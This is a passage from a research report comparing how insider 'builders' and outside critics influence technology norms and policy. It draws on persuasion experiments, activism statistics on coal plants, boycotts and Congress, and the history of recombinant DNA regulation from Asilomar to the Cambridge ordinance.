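A more recent test comes from the partisan debate over President Obama's health care reform. In 2010 many Americans had heard that the reform would create "death panels" with the power to decide whether citizens received care. The provisions behind the rumour actually paid doctors to counsel patients about end-of-life options, according to MIT News. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) reports two survey experiments, run in 2010, on how to correct the rumour. One group read only the rumour, in a mock newspaper story headed "Health Care Reform: Will There Be Death Panels?" (reproduced in *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*). Others read versions that added a correction, and Berinsky varied who gave it.

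Corrections from unlikely sources could make people of any politics more willing to reject the rumour, though Berinsky limits this to "certain circumstances". The unlikely source was a Republican, whose party opposed the reform and stood to gain from the rumour. Berinsky (2017) later wrote that citizens across the ideological spectrum found such Republicans credible. He considers them more credible than non-partisan sources, which many people no longer trust to be neutral. This is a problem for outside experts, whose claim to be heard rests on having no stake in the matter.

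Two differences make it risky to apply the finding to builders. A Republican who rebuts a rumour asks people to worry less, while a builder who gives a warning asks them to worry more. Voters also know which side a senator is on, but few can tell whether an AI researcher who speaks out will lose a career or raise money for a new company. Berinsky's experiments also suggest that outside critics may have an advantage. Repeating a rumour, even to deny it, can make it more familiar and so easier to believe. If warnings work the same way, a campaign that repeats its message for years could change opinions without being especially credible.

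*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, finds that highly credible sources usually persuade more people than less credible ones. Under some conditions, however, high credibility makes a source less persuasive.

### Criticism from inside and outside a group

A builder's colleagues also hear the warning, and many will take it as criticism of their profession. Their reaction helps determine whether norms change. Psychologists have found that people accept criticism of their group more readily from a member than from an outsider, a pattern they call the intergroup sensitivity effect.

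In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002), Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson gave Australians scripts of a person making positive or negative comments about Australia. Participants were surprisingly tolerant of Australian critics but defensive towards foreign ones, and the pattern recurred when the group was university students rather than Australians. In a later experiment, an interviewee called Australians racist and uncultured. Only 5% of respondents strongly disagreed when the interviewee was Australian, but half did when the interviewee was English, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004).

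*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether people prefer insider critics because insiders know more, by varying how much experience of Australia a foreign critic had. Foreigners who had lived there for years met as much defensiveness as those who had never visited. Insiders met less because listeners were more likely to think they meant to be constructive. Similarly, George Wald's expertise did not protect him from James Watson's contempt. The finding weakens the credibility thesis, at least where colleagues are the audience, because that thesis attributes much of the insider's influence to knowledge.

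Insiders can lose their advantage. In a third experiment, Hornsey and Imani found that a lack of experience can count against a critic from inside the group. *Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2019) cites earlier work in which people stopped favouring an insider described as only weakly connected to the group. Former builders such as Geoffrey Hinton may therefore have less influence on their old colleagues as the years pass.

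*Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for group members to take their criticism to outsiders than to keep it within the group. A builder who wants a new law generally has to speak to outsiders, and so may lose some standing with the people whose habits the warning is also meant to change.

Most of the public belongs neither to the builders nor to their organised critics. To find out how people judge criticism that isn't aimed at them, Adelman and Verkuyten had 808 ethnic Dutch participants read about a man whose poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for problems with the reception of refugees. The man had either a typical Dutch name or a Middle Eastern one. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the Dutch-named critic averaged 3.75 when he blamed the Dutch and 2.96 when he blamed refugees. Agreement with the critic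 with a Middle Eastern name averaged 2.92 and 3.21 respectively. Participants applied a general rule that people should criticise their own side, and they agreed less with their own countrymen who broke it.

The preference for internal critics was modest. Agreement averaged 3.48 for critics of their own group and 2.94 for critics of another, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. Even the best-received critic scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so being an insider reduced disagreement but did not win most people over. In follow-up studies, participants considered internal critics more constructive and more expert, so knowledge may matter more than the Australian experiments suggest.

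These Dutch results are probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the striking Australian percentages. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) describe the classic studies as largely underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to measure the effect reliably. They found the effect again in a larger experiment, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance, and were surprised that it was even larger among bystanders than among members of the criticised group. They also found it in people's behaviour, not only in their questionnaire answers. In a set of experiments with 787 participants in all, people would pay more to punish an outside critic than an insider who made the same criticism.

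*Who says we are bad people* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism, particularly when doing nothing might make others see them as bad people. Their response depended on what the critic said and who was watching, and concern for their group's image explained the response. Scientists who dismiss a campaigner in private might therefore respond to the same campaigner in front of a city council or the press.

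### From opinions to laws, budgets and conduct

Nearly all of these results come from questions that people answered minutes after reading a short text. DailyGoods is fictional, so participants who disliked it had no chance to boycott it. Paying to punish a critic is real behaviour, but it is very different from passing a law, withdrawing a grant or abandoning an experiment. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations on attitudes to a company might disappear within a week, or it might matter a great deal if millions of customers shared it, but the experiments did not follow participants for long enough to tell.

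The experiments also leave out several things that affect whether real warnings succeed. Every speaker reaches the same audience, although in practice an engineer's memo may reach ten people and a protest may lead the evening news. Ninova-Solovykh and colleagues point out that activists' networks help them mobilise resources, and that aggressive rhetoric attracts attention but reduces their legitimacy. Every speaker also uses the same words, although a builder's warning may be valuable largely because it contains facts that no outsider has. No company replies in the experiments, whereas a real employer can question an employee's motives or competence, and the audience may hear both accounts several times before forming a view.

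None of these experiments used a warning about AI. An experiment that did would have to vary the speaker's stake separately from the speaker's job, because a chief executive who is raising money and a junior researcher who is about to be fired are both builders. Telling some participants whether the speaker stands to gain or lose from the warning would show whether they respond to what the speaker risks or only to the word "employee".

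Unlike paid survey participants, legislators can question a witness, ask staff to check the claims, and hear from the industry before they vote. They also have to consider their party, their donors and the next election. An official may ignore a builder they find entirely credible if no voter cares, or give way to a campaigner they think is wrong to avoid losing a seat. Messenger experiments measure only persuasion, where insiders are likely to be strongest, and leave out the votes, lawsuits and refused permits that outside critics can also use.

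## Statistical studies of activism inside and outside organisations

Researchers follow many companies, universities or bills for years to learn whether pressure changes what organisations do, and not only what people think of them. They check whether change came sooner or more often where activists had applied pressure. These studies record real decisions, but nobody assigned the activists to their targets at random.

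### Coal plants and the Sierra Club

The most relevant data come from a study of American electric utilities that measured both outside pressure and the interests of groups with a voice inside the company. Schifeling, Lyon and Vasi's *Beyond coal* (2026) examined utilities' decisions to retire coal-fired generators or invest in solar ones. The sample covered 570 retirement announcements involving 1,159 coal generators, plus solar investments by 263 utilities, from 2008 to 2015, according to a summary by Schifeling's university (Fox School of Business, *Beyond coal*, 2026). The researchers used local news coverage to measure pressure from Beyond Coal, a campaign by the environmental group Sierra Club.

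The campaign sped up the retirement of coal generators. Utilities moved more slowly where a closure threatened local jobs or a large part of their own workforce. For-profit utilities responded less to activists than government-owned and cooperative ones did, but they were more likely to retire coal generators when the activists' aims matched those of consumer advocates. They were also more likely to invest in solar when the activists' aims matched those of "prosumers", customers who generate their own solar power.

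Schifeling and colleagues call a group an insider if it supplies something valuable and gets a say in the organisation's decisions in return. This includes consumer advocates, who build nothing and would count as outside critics in a dispute over a new technology. The people who ran the coal plants slowed the change. The study therefore supports one version of the combination thesis, that outsiders achieve more when somebody the company already has to listen to wants the same thing, but it is not evidence that employees' warnings help.

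Local news is also an imperfect measure of pressure. A newspaper may write more about a campaign because a closure already looks likely, and the coverage would then appear to have caused the decision to close.

Several other things were pushing coal plants to close in these years. *Kicking Ash* (2021) compares them using an accelerated failure time model, a method from research on how long machines and patients last. If *T* is the time until a plant retires, the model is

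log *T* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ + σε,

where each *x* is a possible cause and ε is chance. Each cause stretches or shrinks the plant's expected life by a constant proportion. With an invented coefficient of −0.1, for example, a campaign would multiply the plant's remaining time by e^−0.1, or about 0.90, and so shorten it by a tenth. Using data from 2008 to 2016, the researchers found that environmental regulation, steadier natural gas prices, heavier use of renewable capacity and the Beyond Coal campaign had all hastened retirements. They found no evidence that the level of gas prices had done so.

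Whether regulation or the campaign mattered more depends on whether the effects are measured in total or per plant. *What's really driving coal power's demise?*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that 348 coal units retired or switched to gas in that period. A federal rule on air pollution that drifts across state lines had the largest total effect, taking an estimated 1,170 years off the combined expected life of the units it covered. The Sierra Club's campaign had the most impact per targeted plant, according to EcoWatch's reprint of the article. The campaign often works through lawsuits and pressure on state and local politicians, so a model that treats regulation as a separate cause may attribute some of the campaign's effect to the rules.

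How a plant earns its money also matters. Davis and Weber (2025), in *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?*, found that regulated generating units were 45% less likely to close between 2010 and 2023 than unregulated ones. If campaigners concentrated on either group, a study that didn't adjust for this difference would misestimate their influence.

### How a change spreads to organisations nobody targeted

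Activists rarely have the resources to campaign against every organisation in an industry, so their effect on a technology's course depends partly on whether other organisations copy the ones that give in. Briscoe, Gupta and Anner studied this in *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 2015), which examined a campaign against the clothing company Russell Athletic. Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. In 2009, United Students Against Sweatshops spent nine months pressing American universities, Russell's biggest organisational customers, to stop buying from it. More than 75 major universities, many of which the activists had never targeted, pledged to cut ties unless the factory reopened, and the company gave way.

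The researchers analysed the campaign's tactics and interviewed activists and administrators, including some at universities the students had not targeted. Their summary, *For activists, disruption gains attention, but education changes minds* (2016), describes two phases. The students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few targeted universities to drop Russell but did not start the cascade they had hoped for. Administrators elsewhere thought that universities should not yield to intimidation. The organisers then took workers from the closed factory on a short tour of campuses to describe how the company had treated them. The tour worked at both targeted and untargeted universities.

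The reasoning about costly warnings helps explain the difference. When a university drops a supplier after a sit-in, its peers learn little about the supplier, because the university may only have wanted to end the sit-in. If it drops the supplier after hearing from the workers, its peers have some reason to think the complaint is sound.

This is only one campaign, and its tactics came in a fixed order. Several universities had already dropped Russell by the time the workers toured, so later ones may have joined because the campaign was winning. Briscoe and his co-authors accept that early disruption can draw attention and make later persuasion easier, which resembles a radical flank effect. The persuasive evidence also came from former factory workers, whom most administrators would not have met if outside activists hadn't paid for the trip. The campaign is therefore better evidence for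 insiders and outsiders working together than for choosing persuasion over disruption.

### Boycotts, shareholders and share prices

Companies often refuse activists' demands and then change anyway. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a study by Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule of 300 randomly chosen companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1993 and 2009. Companies gave in to about 22% of the 210 boycotts in the study, and shareholder resolutions almost never won a majority. But the companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to set up a social responsibility committee or publish a social responsibility report. Over the period, the share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report rose from almost none to about 26%.

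Some of these reports and committees were probably token gestures, but King argues that they tend to last and that they bring people into the company who believe in the activists' cause. A company that lacks the expertise to write a long report hires specialists, some of them former activists. Outside pressure can therefore create insiders who later argue for change. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years. After campus protests, it adopted a code of conduct and began audits in 1999, and it formed a responsibility committee in 2001. The study's main weakness is that large, famous companies attract activists and also have their own reasons to publish such reports. Forming a committee also doesn't necessarily change what a company makes.

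King's work on shareholders comes closer to comparing insiders with outsiders. Kellogg Insight reports his finding that shareholder activism affects long-term financial performance more than boycotts do, because analysts assume that shareholders have inside knowledge. Vasi and King (2012) give a more specific result in *Social Movements, Risk Perceptions, and Economic Outcomes*, which uses data on environmental activism against US companies from 2004 to 2008. Activism by primary stakeholders, groups such as shareholders with a direct stake in the company, raised the company's perceived environmental risk, which in turn lowered its financial performance. Analysts and shareholders may both have been reacting to the same bad practices, in which case the activism would look more powerful than it was.

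This report's definition of builders would include shareholders because they fund the work, but an outside critic can gain a shareholder's rights by buying a few shares. The animal rights group PETA, for example, held shares in more than 80 companies in 2010 and wrote its resolutions to attract as much press coverage as possible. The results for shareholders therefore do not show how investors respond when a technology's real backers lose confidence in it.

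Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention, and that lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perceptions of risk. Traditional activist groups relied on protests and boycotts, while religious groups and activist investors more often sued or forced a shareholder vote.

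Protests do seem to worry investors a little. The usual way to measure this is an event study, which estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and then adds up the departures from that pattern around the day of the protest:

abnormal return on day *t* = *R*ₜ − (α + β*M*ₜ),

where *R*ₜ is the return on the company's shares, *M*ₜ is the market's return, and α and β come from the months before. Across 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990, shares returned about 1% less than expected in the 26 trading days around the protest. The shortfall was only 0.4% in the 274 cases where no merger, lawsuit, earnings announcement or similar event fell in the same weeks. Protests about workers or consumers cost companies more than protests about other issues, and longer newspaper articles went with larger losses. The number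 of protesters made no clear difference. A protest about a danger to the general public, with no threat to sales or staffing, may therefore trouble investors less. These figures also cover only protests that a national newspaper thought worth reporting.

### Testimony and legislation in Congress

Outside groups can also gain influence by supplying expertise, which people often assume only builders have. Sarah Soule and Scott Ganz studied who testified at US House of Representatives hearings on species and forest protection from 1988 to 2014. In *Greening the Congressional Record*, they report that environmental movement organisations testified in greater numbers at hearings on proposed legislation than at exploratory or investigative ones, while other kinds of organisation showed no similar increase. They attribute this to the groups' scientific expertise and perceived legitimacy. In LegBranch's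 *Learning about legislative learning*, they point out that movements are usually studied as a sign of what voters want, but also produce scientific knowledge.

*It Takes More Than Mass Protests to Drive Change* (Waikar, 2019) describes this result as greater influence on policymaking, but the data do not establish that. Soule and Ganz counted witnesses and did not trace whether testimony changed a bill. Legislators choose the witnesses and may invite those who support what they already plan to do. The category of environmental organisations is also broad, and Waikar's examples include Safari Club International, which represents hunters.

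In a draft study of the American environmental movement, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) found that the movement directly affected how often Congress took up environmental issues, but not whether it passed laws. Congress passed more environmental laws when those issues were prominent on its agenda, so the movement may have influenced legislation indirectly. The published version, *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (2010), covers 1961 to 1990 and examines protest alongside the movement's organisational strength and its work through official channels. However, three decades in one country is a small sample, and much else about environmental politics changed in those years.

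The draft's result fits the earlier finding by Amenta and colleagues that protest matters most when legislators are setting their agenda. Marco Giugni's comparison of ecology, antinuclear and peace movements also suggests that protest influences policy most when the public supports the movement and it has allies in government.

### Employees as activists

Research on employees who campaign within their own organisations relies more on case studies than on large samples. These employees tend to adapt the organisation's own procedures and appeal to the personal values of the people in charge, according to a 2016 review by Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta, summarised in E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* The same article explains that Briscoe and Gupta place activists on a spectrum by how much they know about their target and how much they depend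 on it. Employees know their employer well and depend on it heavily. Their knowledge helps them choose an argument that will work, but their dependence discourages tactics that might get them fired.

Employees may also need different motives from outside activists, who often act out of anger. King and two colleagues found that anger does not move employees to act in the same way, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism*.

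Employees have won some real changes. de Bakker, den Hond and colleagues (2013), in *Social Movements, Civil Society and Corporations*, cite research showing that networks of gay and lesbian employees helped make domestic partner benefits an accepted practice among Fortune 500 companies. They also cite studies of the internal movements behind university recycling programmes and better working conditions for junior hospital doctors. *Inhabited ecosystems* examines the campaign for partner benefits at 24 organisations in Minneapolis–St Paul in the mid-1990s and traces how employee activists advanced change within and between organisations.

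None of these changes threatened what the organisation existed to do. A company can extend health insurance to more families and sell exactly the same products. *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges* (Heucher, Alt and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its definition of the insiders it reviews, who pursue changes whose purposes are distinct from the organisation's core strategies and operations. A biologist who wants to halt her laboratory's main experiment, or an engineer who thinks his company's next product is too dangerous to build, is asking the organisation to give up much more, and can probably expect less success than employee activists have had.

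### Why the causes are hard to separate

Activists choose their targets, so a campaign can look effective without achieving anything if it picks targets that were likely to change anyway. Suppose that, of 40 old coal plants and 60 newer ones, half of the old plants and a tenth of the newer ones will close whatever anyone does. A campaign with no effect targets 30 old plants and 10 newer ones. Sixteen of its 40 targets close (40%), compared with 10 of the other 60 (about 17%). Comparing plants of the same age would show that the campaign had no effect. But campaigners may also choose targets using information that no dataset contains, such as a utility's private doubts about a plant.

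Success rates can also understate the effect of activism. Activists sometimes target a prominent, stubborn organisation because others will follow if it gives in, and they succeed less often than they would with the same effort against an average organisation.

The main problem in studying insiders is timing. An engineer who hears that management is already reconsidering a project has good reason to speak up, because she faces less risk and is more likely to succeed. Her warning will come just before the change, but may have had no effect on it. Researchers also count activism using newspapers, which rarely report private persuasion. The available data therefore overstate some insiders' influence and omit that of others.

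A proper comparison would need both kinds of pressure in the same dataset. If *B* records whether builders warned and *C* whether outside critics campaigned, a researcher could estimate

change = β₀ + β₁*B* + β₂*C* + β₃(*B* × *C*).

The credibility thesis predicts a large β₁, while the combination thesis predicts a large β₃, with β₁ and β₂ close to zero. Estimating all three requires cases with neither kind of pressure, with each alone, and with both. Few datasets record both inside and outside pressure. Schifeling and colleagues come closest with their result for consumer advocates and activists, but they measured utilities' relationships with workers and other groups, not whether anyone inside had given a warning.

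### From coal and clothing to a new technology

Coal was already in decline when the Sierra Club campaigned against it. *Inertia Busters* (Schifeling, Lyon and Vasi, 2019), an earlier version of the utilities study, describes the campaign as hastening companies' exit from a declining technology as the alternatives became more economical. According to Canary Media, coal supplied half of US electricity in 2010 and now supplies about a seventh, though the artificial intelligence boom is among the things complicating the end of the campaign. Persuading a company to close an ageing plant a few years early is much easier than persuading it to give up a product that investors expect to be very profitable, so the size of the effects on coal is a poor guide to how much activism would affect a technology that is still growing.

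In the clothing campaign, universities' threat to leave Russell was believable because they could buy sweatshirts from another supplier at little cost. Pressure through customers is weaker when only a few companies can make a product, and has almost no force when the customer is a government that wants a weapon. The factory workers could also describe things that had already happened to them. People who warn about a new technology often have no such witnesses, because the harm they describe has not occurred yet.

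The benefit of finding allies with a say in the organisation is more likely to apply to other technologies, because nothing about it is specific to coal. Outside critics of a new technology might look for such allies among its investors, insurers or large customers, as well as its builders. But the choice of ally affected what the utilities did. Support from consumer advocates helped activists get coal plants closed, while support from prosumers brought investment in solar power, which a utility could make without closing its coal plants. Similarly, a company under pressure over a new technology can pay for more safety research and go on building the product.

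## Recombinant DNA: Asilomar, Cambridge and Congress

The history of recombinant DNA nearly provides the comparison that the statistical studies lack, because builders and outsiders pressed for restraint at different times. From 1971 to early 1975, nearly all the pressure came from biologists who did the work. From 1976 to 1978, residents, environmental groups and legislators also pressed for restraint, while many of the biologists changed their minds. In the 1980s and 1990s, outsiders fought over modified organisms in open fields with little support from the people who made them.

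The technique relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of them left "sticky" ends, so a fragment from one organism would join a fragment from any other. A biologist could now insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and let the bacterium *E. coli* copy it. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene, antibiotic resistance or part of a tumour virus might infect a worker, survive and spread.

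### Builders raise the alarm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). No law or grant condition required him to stop, and the public did not know about the experiment.

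Wider alarm began in June 1973 at a Gordon conference, one of a series of informal specialist meetings. After Herbert Boyer described how easily the new enzyme joined different DNA molecules, two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and also voted to publish the request. In their letter of 17 July, Singer and Söll warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

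The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up, and he told Time that he was "really shocked". In July 1974, he and his colleagues published what became known as the Berg letter, which contained four requests:

1. Scientists everywhere should voluntarily put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.
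2. They should weigh carefully any plan to link animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses.
3. The director of NIH should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that some biologists disagreed with the moratorium but all of them observed it. This required a real sacrifice from some. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, pledged to stop experiments of the first type that he was already doing. The moratorium is strong evidence that builders can change norms on their own, since nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored it. But it was an easy test, because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months.

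### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

The Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists received invitations, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg made the final choice of participants. Sixteen journalists could attend on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended.

The organisers excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. This was a choice, because Berg had run an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, that discussed the social and ethical implications of engineering genes with viruses (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, questions how representative the conference was. One notable absentee was Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against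 biological weapons and could have explained the threat they posed.

Some critics were biologists themselves. On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The signers did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the technique wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed it at the conference.

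The participants agreed on two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out. Researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment meant barriers such as safety cabinets and controlled air flow. Biological containment, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting, meant using bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

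If the two kinds of barrier fail independently, their failure rates multiply. To use invented numbers, if one bacterium in 1,000 escapes a laboratory and one escaped bacterium in 100 million survives, the chance that any given bacterium will do both is one in 100 billion. The scheme's weak point was its estimate of risk, because the scientists had agreed to postpone the experiments that would have measured the danger.

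On the last evening, lawyers described the liability that scientists might face after an accident, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. One of them was the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

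On 28 February, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The builders had obtained rules tied to federal funding before any public campaign began, as the credibility thesis predicts. But NIH was also a builder, since it paid for much of the research and ran its own laboratories. Berg and his colleagues had persuaded their own funder, which is easier than persuading a legislature.

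Turning the statement into guidelines took another 16 months, until June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required only standard laboratory precautions, to P4, which required airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets. They also required weakened microbes for some riskier experiments and continued to ban the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement, and pressure from outsiders may be part of the reason. Members of Science for the People and others had attacked a draft in August 1975 as a retreat from earlier positions. NIH held a public meeting in February 1976, but environmental groups later complained that officials had reduced the public's comments to ten pages of questions and changed little except wording. If the groups were right, most of the tightening came before the meeting, from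 an argument largely among scientists.

### How Cambridge wrote its own law

The first large public confrontation took place at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in early 1976. Susan Wright, a faculty member who later wrote *Molecular Politics*, raised the issue. More than 600 people attended a two-day forum, but faculty committees approved the research almost unanimously, on condition that it followed the coming NIH guidelines.

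In Cambridge, the city government helped opponents of the research. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, and several of its biologists objected. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe a university review of the plan, and a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. Mayor Vellucci then called the hearings of June and July 1976. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat the research as a matter of municipal public health. Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to remove "causes of sickness", so Cambridge could act without waiting for Congress or proving that NIH was wrong.

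On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager appointed nine residents to the board, none of them a research scientist. The chair gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The other members included a nurse, two physicians, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, and that Harvard and MIT researchers meanwhile set up street counters and brought council representatives into their laboratories. George Wald, who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it, both told the paper that the board had impressed them.

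The board recommended that the research go ahead under extra safeguards. On 7 February 1977, Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. It failed, and he joined the unanimous vote for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every such experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, and added these requirements:

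- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Their safety committees had to include technicians and at least one community member with no tie to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve.
- Every P3 experiment had to use weakened organisms of at least a standard called EK2, and the city banned anything that needed stricter containment than this combination.
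- Institutions had to check the purity of the host strain and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect the organisms in their workers, including in the gut, and report any unusual illness to the city.
- Laboratories working at P2 or P3 had to be effectively free of rodents and insects.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals and inspect laboratories.
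- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

If NIH later lowered the containment level required for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval before using the lower level. The council had therefore protected its ordinance against the relaxation that critics expected from NIH. The review board deserves the credit for these additions, but it built them on the scientists' guidelines.

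David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the Cambridge ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* that workers in one Harvard laboratory believed the restrictions had lost them a discovery that a California team made in spring 1977. In that instance, the rules changed who made the discovery but perhaps not when it was made.

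The local rules outlasted the fear that produced them. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed its ordinance. Biogen, which Phillip Sharp co-founded, discovered this in 1980 while looking for a laboratory site and negotiated a new version, which the council passed the next year. A company executive reasoned that the battle "has been fought" in Cambridge, while nearby towns were still unpredictable. Scheffler counts 90 communities in the Boston area with such rules by 2024, many of them adopted after the industry began promoting Cambridge's model to reassure lenders. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines. Outsiders won the first of these rules, but the industry later helped spread them because it benefited from them.

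### Why Congress passed nothing

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. On 11 November 1976, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the secretary of health, education and welfare to close this gap. They argued that a modified microbe could cause communicable disease, which section 361 of the Public Health Service Act already allowed the secretary to control. They asked for public hearings on whether the research should continue at all, and for the guidelines to apply to everyone in the meantime. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had attended Asilomar, supplied a letter criticising the guidelines for neglecting ecological and evolutionary hazards. The department never used section 361 to impose the guidelines, and in 1978 its lawyers were still advising that the secretary might exceed his authority by doing so.

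Senator Edward Kennedy complained after Asilomar that the scientists "were making public policy" in private. His first bill, to create a commission on new biomedical science, passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 distinct bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law.

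Kennedy's 1977 bill would have taken control away from biologists. Six of the 11 members of its national commission would have been non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The commission would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Companies and universities could have faced stricter local rules on top of the federal ones.

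Many researchers had asked Congress for a law that spring because local opposition was interrupting their work and they wanted uniform national rules. As the bills grew stricter, several of the people who had raised the original alarm worked to block the toughest provisions, according to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*. Maxine Singer had already used her early warning to argue against a law. In January 1977, she reminded a congressman that she had been among the first to warn of the hazards and told him that the NIH guidelines were "quite stringent". In June, according to the National Library of Medicine, she told a California legislator that only national standards could balance safety and research.

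The scientists who opposed the bills had some evidence that they had lacked in 1974. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. By 1978 scientists had also used the technique to make human insulin, so legislators could weigh a visible benefit against a hazard that had not appeared. Critics such as the MIT biologist Jonathan King replied that NIH had no programme to measure how dangerous the experiments were.

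Harvard lobbied hard in the House. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", which hired a representative and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Harvard mainly wanted a clause letting federal standards override local ones such as Cambridge's. Kennedy supported cities' right to set stricter standards, so the House and Senate versions conflicted on the point that mattered most to both Harvard and the towns.

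Lobbying only partly explains why the bill failed. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, Victor McElheny, a reporter who covered the dispute, also blames hostility between the chairmen of a House committee and its subcommittee. Spivak and colleagues suggest that ethical concern never reached the level needed for a majority. The builders helped to block the bill they feared, but they did not get the one they wanted either. Harvard would have accepted a federal law that overrode Cambridge's, but Congress did not pass one.

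Biologists' influence is clearer in New York State, where the governor vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977 after what McElheny calls "furious lobbying" by biologists. Their influence was limited even there, since New York was one of only two states that did pass laws, along with Maryland, according to Spivak and colleagues.

### How the rules loosened

NIH proposed weaker containment rules while Congress was still considering the bills. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, called this a political move to soften the standards before a law could fix them in place. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were a year old and predated the current legislation. But according to King, NIH's director had said at a meeting that he wanted the changes approved before a law took effect.

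The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978, after the bills had stalled. This order of events fits the pre-emption thesis, but new evidence about *E. coli* had arrived in between and could also explain the change. The revision also gave outsiders a role in approving experiments, because Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, required local safety committees to include members from outside the institution. Cambridge had demanded this almost two years earlier, and Kennedy's bill had contained a similar requirement.

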